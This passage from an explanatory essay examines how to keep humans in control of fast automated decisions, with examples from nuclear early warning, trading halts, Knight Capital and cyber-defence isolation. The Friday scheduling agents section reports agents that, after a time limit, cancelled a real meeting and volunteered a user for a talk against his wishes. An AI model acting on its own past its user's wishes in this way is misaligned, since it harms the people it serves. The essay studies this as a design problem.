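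This reply is right about any reason for doubt that somebody anticipated. After 1979, for example, the US military built a separate centre for testing its warning software, so that simulated attacks would no longer run on the live system. A person is more useful for reasons that nobody has written down, such as a colleague's plan to run an exercise. It is also hard to choose a prior for an unprecedented crisis. A prior of 1 in 100,000, set in peacetime, might be much too low in a real war, and a machine that raised its prior automatically as tension grew could contribute to Schelling's spiral, though people can make both mistakes too.

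Human oversight also doesn't guarantee that the person on duty will act as Petrov did. He later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he thought someone else on duty that night would have reported an attack.

The historical record may make human judgement look better than it is. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review points out that nobody counts the occasions when a warning system correctly stayed silent, and cautions against drawing too much from one case. More seriously, the worst failures might leave nobody to record them, as could have happened if an officer had wrongly confirmed an attack in 1983 and a nuclear war had followed.

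The record also can't show how often people would dismiss a real attack, because there has never been one. The officers were right every time, but a system that labeled every warning a false alarm would have been too.

Besides Petrov's case, a US Senate report counted 147 alarms in the 18 months to June 1980 that led officers to confer about a possible threat. None ended in a launch. This sample is much larger, but it is still fairly consistent with one mistaken launch in every 50 such alarms, or about two a year at the rate alarms were occurring. Most of the alarms were probably easy to dismiss, and any launch would have required several people to make the same mistake. The record is therefore good evidence that the whole chain of people and sensors usually works, but weak evidence about what the people contribute to it.

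### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. These were political statements with no means of verification. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it relatively easy to disown the idea of an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but haven't yet formally committed to renouncing it.

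Two members of the US Congress asked Donald Trump in September 2026 to get such a commitment from Xi, as The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports. Later that month, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

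Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major operation should start without a human. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions or nuclear weapons.

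The American version covers more kinds of decision than the 2024 statement, but being "involved" may require less than being in control. For example, an officer who clicks "approve" after four seconds is involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day to discuss nuclear risks. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) describes the results as modest. According to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), the three leaders' declaration repeated the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev against nuclear war. Little else supports these promises. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

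Perry World House is nevertheless hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement wouldn't go out of date as fast as the AI itself.

A promise that a human will make the final decision does not specify how much time or information the human will have. A president could keep the promise with three minutes to decide and a briefing written entirely by an AI. If the AI had mistaken sunlight for missiles, the president would be no better able than the AI to notice the mistake.

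The automation game may explain why governments find this promise easy to make. A country whose submarines can survive an attack gains little by launching a few minutes sooner (s is small), and a mistaken launch would be catastrophic (e is enormous), so it does better to keep human approval whatever its rival does. A country that fears losing most of its weapons in a first strike gives up more by making this promise. China has more reason to worry about this than the United States and Russia, because it has just over 600 warheads and they have more than 5,000 each. Governments have made no comparable promise about air defence or cyberwarfare, where a few seconds can matter much more and a single mistake usually does less harm.

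## Deciding earlier, or stopping the clock

Designers who promise to keep a person involved still have to decide what the machine should do if that person hasn't answered when time runs out. They can set a time limit and a default action, ask people to decide beforehand, or slow events down until people can keep up. Each option has drawbacks, and the best choice depends largely on which mistakes people can undo later.

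### How long to wait for an answer

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe software assistants that helped run their research group. Each assistant, called Friday, could postpone or cancel a meeting, tell colleagues that its user would miss it, or volunteer its user to give a talk. When it was unsure, it asked the user.

An early version of Friday waited until the user replied, so colleagues sat in meeting rooms waiting for answers that never came. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. This led to new failures. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe didn't want to give.

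The researchers then worked out how to calculate the value of different limits. Let P(t) be the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) the chance that no reply has come by time T. A human answer is worth Q_H, the machine's own answer is worth Q_M, and waiting until t costs W(t). If the machine waits until T and then decides for itself, the expected value is:

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)(Q_H − W(t)) dt + S(T)(Q_M − W(T))

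Differentiating with respect to T and dividing by S(T) gives the value of waiting a moment longer, which is r(Q_H − Q_M) − W′(T). Here r = P(T)/S(T), the rate at which replies arrive when none has come so far. The machine should therefore keep waiting while:

r × (Q_H − Q_M) > W′(T)

The machine should keep waiting only while the reply rate times the advantage of a human answer exceeds the loss from a little more delay. Suppose replies arrive at a rate of 0.1 a second, a human answer is worth 5 more than the machine's, and waiting t seconds loses 0.05t². The expected gain from waiting is then 0.5 a second, and the loss grows by 0.1t a second. The two are equal after five seconds, so the machine should stop waiting then.

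| Time limit | Chance of a reply | Gain from replies | Average cost of waiting | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 18% | 0.91 | 0.18 | +0.73 |
| 5 seconds | 39% | 1.97 | 0.90 | +1.07 |
| 10 seconds | 63% | 3.16 | 2.64 | +0.52 |
| 15 seconds | 78% | 3.88 | 4.42 | −0.54 |
| No limit | 100% | 5.00 | 10.00 | −5.00 |

This person takes ten seconds on average to reply, so with the best limit, five seconds, the machine decides alone in most cases. A ten-second limit would let the person answer much more often but would halve the net gain.

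If every second of delay does the same harm and the reply rate stays constant, the rule gives the same result at every moment, so the machine should either wait indefinitely or never ask. In practice, silence is evidence that nobody is there. If there is an even chance that the person in the example has left the desk and will never reply, the machine should stop waiting after about 2.2 seconds instead of five.

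A single limit is also unlikely to suit every situation. Friday's users took about five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when asked whether to give a talk.

The rule needs the value of the answer the person will actually give in the time available. In the earlier notation, the advantage of a human answer is m·c·G − (1 − m)·w·H, which can be negative for a hurried reviewer. In that case, the machine shouldn't ask. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using such rules for today's AI agents. The rules would have to account for whether a person is available, what the agent has permission to do, and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

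### Approval, veto and mistakes that people can undo

Once the limit passes, silence means no if the machine needs approval, and yes if a person only has a veto.

Suppose the proposed action is right with probability p. Acting wrongly does harm A, and wrongly failing to act does harm N. Letting the action go ahead is the better default when p × N is greater than (1 − p) × A, or:

p > A / (A + N)

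For example, a bank's computer may flag a payment as possibly fraudulent. If holding an honest payment for an hour does 1 unit of harm, and releasing a fraudulent one does 50 because the money is lost for good, the bank should hold the payment by default when the chance of fraud is above about 2%.

Suppose an AI agent wants to delete what looks like a duplicate database. Keeping a useless copy does harm of 1, but deleting the only copy does harm of 1,000. The agent would have to be more than 99.9% sure the database is a duplicate before it could treat silence as permission. If the company keeps a backup, so that a mistaken deletion does harm of only 10, the threshold falls to about 91%. An agent that is 95% sure should then go ahead unless somebody objects.

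In both examples, the safer default leaves people able to change their minds. The same is true of the cancelled research meeting. Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday should have postponed meetings in such cases to give the user more time to answer. They also proposed that an agent could make a reversible decision at once and let the user undo it.

A less obvious problem with a veto is that silence can mean either that the person agrees or that they are away. Air defence is harder still, because shooting down an airliner and losing a ship are both irreversible.

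### Deciding in advance

Pre-authorisation means deciding beforehand what a machine may do. It needs limits, because a commander who simply allows a weapon to "defend the ship" has left most of the decision to the machine. For example, a captain who expects a missile attack and permits a gun to fire by itself could limit that permission in four ways.

| Limit | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Within 5 km of the ship | Keeps the gun from engaging distant traffic |
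| Time | The next two hours | The captain's knowledge goes out of date |
| Target type | Objects below 100 metres, approaching at over 250 m/s | Excludes helicopters and normal airliner flights |
| Number of actions | Four engagements | Caps the harm if the captain or the computer is wrong |

The time limit can make a large difference. If there is a 1% chance each hour that a friendly jet will fly low and fast towards the ship, the chance is about 2% over two hours but 21% over a day. The limit on the number of engagements matters because a computer can repeat its mistakes. If a faulty sensor makes it misidentify one friendly jet, it may misidentify the next one too.

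One objection to deciding earlier is that people can't foresee the case that will arise. The captain might not anticipate that a damaged friendly jet will try to reach the ship with its radio dead. A fixed rule would make no exception for the jet, but a person watching at the time might recognise it.

But a rule written slowly in advance can be better than a hurried decision about a single case. Suppose an operator with five seconds to decide is right 80% of the time, while a rule that experts wrote over several months is right in 95% of the cases they foresaw and 40% of those they didn't. The rule does better overall as long as fewer than about 27% of cases are unforeseen. The aviation rule that pilots should follow a collision alert rather than a controller's instruction rests on similar reasoning, as does the 30-minute rule for nuclear plants.

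This reply is weaker against an enemy who looks for cases that the rule doesn't cover. If the gun ignores anything slower than 250 m/s, the enemy can send a slower missile. So even if only 5% of cases in exercises are unforeseen, the share in a real attack could be much higher. The captain can set the gun to refer unusual objects to a person, but this helps only if the computer recognises them as unusual early enough.

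Writers also disagree about how much people should decide in advance. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, want commanders to set intent, parameters and engagement criteria, within which machines observe and act at their own speed. They would still leave the final decision to use force to a person, because they consider the loss of accountability unacceptable. In reply to this kind of proposal, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that keeping a person at the "decide" step limits the whole cycle to human speed. It also argues that when operators can't check a machine's decisions, more of the responsibility lies with the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the machine could do.

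With several minutes available, an army can have both advance limits and a meaningful final decision. With five seconds, it probably has to choose.

Allies that share a weapon network may also give its machines different permissions. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines a NATO operation in which one country requires a person to authorise each engagement and another lets machines act inside a "pre-approved box". Oktenli proposes that each country declare its rule in machine-readable form and that the shared system follow the strictest one. This would keep cautious countries from taking part in strikes they had forbidden, but one ally's slower approval could delay the defence of another that would have allowed automatic fire.

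### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

Friday could also give its user more time to reply by postponing a meeting. Scerri and colleagues calculated that, in one version of their model, postponing helps most when the chance of a quick reply is neither very high nor very low, because someone who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and someone who is away won't use it. Postponing can also go on too long. One user's Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

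Financial exchanges can give all traders more time by suspending trading. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In that account, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini futures at 2:32 pm. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The investor's algorithm had a target selling rate of 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

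By 2:45:28, the orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is designed to interrupt chain reactions in which falling prices set off automatic sell orders that push prices down further. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. Trading then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the futures were almost back to where they had started.

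The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the recovery to the pause, which let traders supply the missing orders. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a single crash what would have happened without the pause. The recovery is also weak evidence for human oversight, because five seconds is too little time for most people to work out why a market is collapsing but plenty for a trading program to submit an order. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

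Some individual shares kept falling despite the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel those trades. People who couldn't have reviewed the trades as they happened could still reverse them a few hours later.

### Trading halts and their effects

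American regulators responded to the crash with automatic pauses for individual shares. They later replaced these with the "limit up-limit down" rules, described in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017). Computers set a band of permitted prices around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the orders to buy or sell reach the edge of the band and stay there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it on every market for five minutes, and an auction follows.

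The 15 seconds work like the waiting rule, since they allow a brief chance for new orders before a default takes effect. Moise and Flaherty found that most of these episodes ended within that time, but found no overall reduction in cancelled trades, their measure of clear mistakes, compared with the earlier pauses.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between 2010 and 2014 with similar price movements from before the pause rules existed. Pauses helped prices settle at a new level, but they also increased volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. Volatility rose even before the pauses began. One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a pause rush to trade before it, which helps trigger it.

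Kasahara and Yamada (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, which examined 500 large companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. They estimated that a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31% and also narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The news that triggers a pause also makes prices more volatile afterwards, so simply comparing paused shares with others would be misleading. Kasahara and Yamada instead relied on the way Tokyo sets its triggers. These are fixed in yen, in steps that depend on the share price, so the movement needed to trigger a pause varies between roughly 1.5% and 3% for reasons that have little to do with the company.

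Order records suggest that the pauses helped because some investors placed orders against the price movement while trading was suspended. About 14% of the movement had reversed by the time trading resumed. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which are the conditions in which regulators would most want a pause to work.

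Kasahara and Yamada argue that the American comparison may reflect other changes in the market between the two periods. The Tokyo study also measured something different, the effect of one extra pause in a market where everyone already expects pauses, so it can't detect harm from the expectation itself. Most of the Tokyo pauses came at the morning opening, and half lasted three minutes or less. The evidence therefore supports some kinds of pause in some markets, but doesn't show that stopping is generally calming.

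A pause is also of little use if the information that people need doesn't arrive before it ends. On 24 August 2015, many shares didn't start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, so investors struggled to value funds that held those shares but traded separately. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day, of which 1,058 involved 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that five minutes wasn't long enough for the underlying markets to stabilise, so some securities soon halted again.

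### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, staff at the American broker Knight Capital had about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program, but they didn't understand what was wrong. The program's trades lost the firm over $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old program. When the market opened, the signal switched the old program on again, and the program kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

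Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool didn't show the account's limit or stop Knight from sending orders after exceeding it. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old program there too and made things worse.

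The router kept trading by default while people investigated. Disconnecting it would have cost Knight some business, but leaving it on led to losses averaging about $10 million a minute. At that rate, the waiting rule would have favoured disconnecting it almost at once and looking for the fault afterwards. But Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

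An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to a system that could block orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, so at the average rate the total would have reached $2 million in about a second.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

In cyber defence, a machine can often take a reversible action at once and a person can review it later. If security software detects signs that an intruder has taken over an office computer, it can cut the computer's network connections. A person then examines the evidence and either cleans the computer or reconnects it.

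Defenders have reasons to want this speed. The Cipher Brief article cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the US cyber agency CISA issued guidance in December 2026 on defending against AI-driven attacks. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Is Empowering Cyberdefense* (2026), leading security teams already use AI agents to detect, isolate and patch threats in hours instead of days.

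Companies that sell defences have an interest in making attacks sound fast. In the Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn*, the technology chief of the security company Trellix calls for detection within 15 minutes. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out in *Machine Speed is a lie*, written as MalwareTech (2026), that worms have spread automatically for decades. He argues that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks don't need AI. Two months before the WannaCry attack, for instance, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used, so people had time to decide to install it, and those who did had no need to make a fast decision during the attack.

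When prevention fails, automatic isolation can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose one alarm in 100 is real, and an infected computer left connected for an hour infects 20 others, which take 160 hours of work to clean. If a reviewer reconnects a healthy computer after an hour, its user loses an hour of work. For every 100 alarms, isolation saves 160 hours of cleaning and wastes 99 hours of users' time. If each review takes ten minutes, the reviews add 17 hours, leaving a net saving of about 44 hours.

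The benefit depends on prompt review. If reviewers fall behind and each healthy computer stays disconnected for an eight-hour working day, the false alarms waste 792 hours and the policy does harm. An attacker could also set off false alarms to make the defender disconnect its own staff. One precaution is to limit how many computers the software can isolate without a person's approval.

Some actions are harder to reverse than they look. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Isolating a computer that controls hospital equipment could hurt a patient before anyone reconnects it. The Cipher Brief article therefore argues for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects, instead of one "human in the loop" policy for everything.

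### When nobody can stop the clock

A pause works only if the people who call it control the process being paused. An exchange can stop matching orders, and a company under attack can disconnect its own computers even though the attacker won't stop. A ship's crew can't pause an incoming missile, so it can gain time only by arranging beforehand for earlier warning.

Slowing trading on only some exchanges can make a disruption worse. During the 2010 Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' hypothesis that this worsened the disruption. Slowing trading on one exchange might have worked when that exchange handled most trading, but by 2010 traders could easily send their orders elsewhere. Later American rules avoid this problem by applying each pause to every market.

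No regulator can impose a pause on two hostile armies. An army that pauses gives its enemy more time to act, which is an advantage unless the army's forces can survive the delay or each side can check that the other has stopped. The pressure to avoid giving the enemy that advantage also drives the race to automate.
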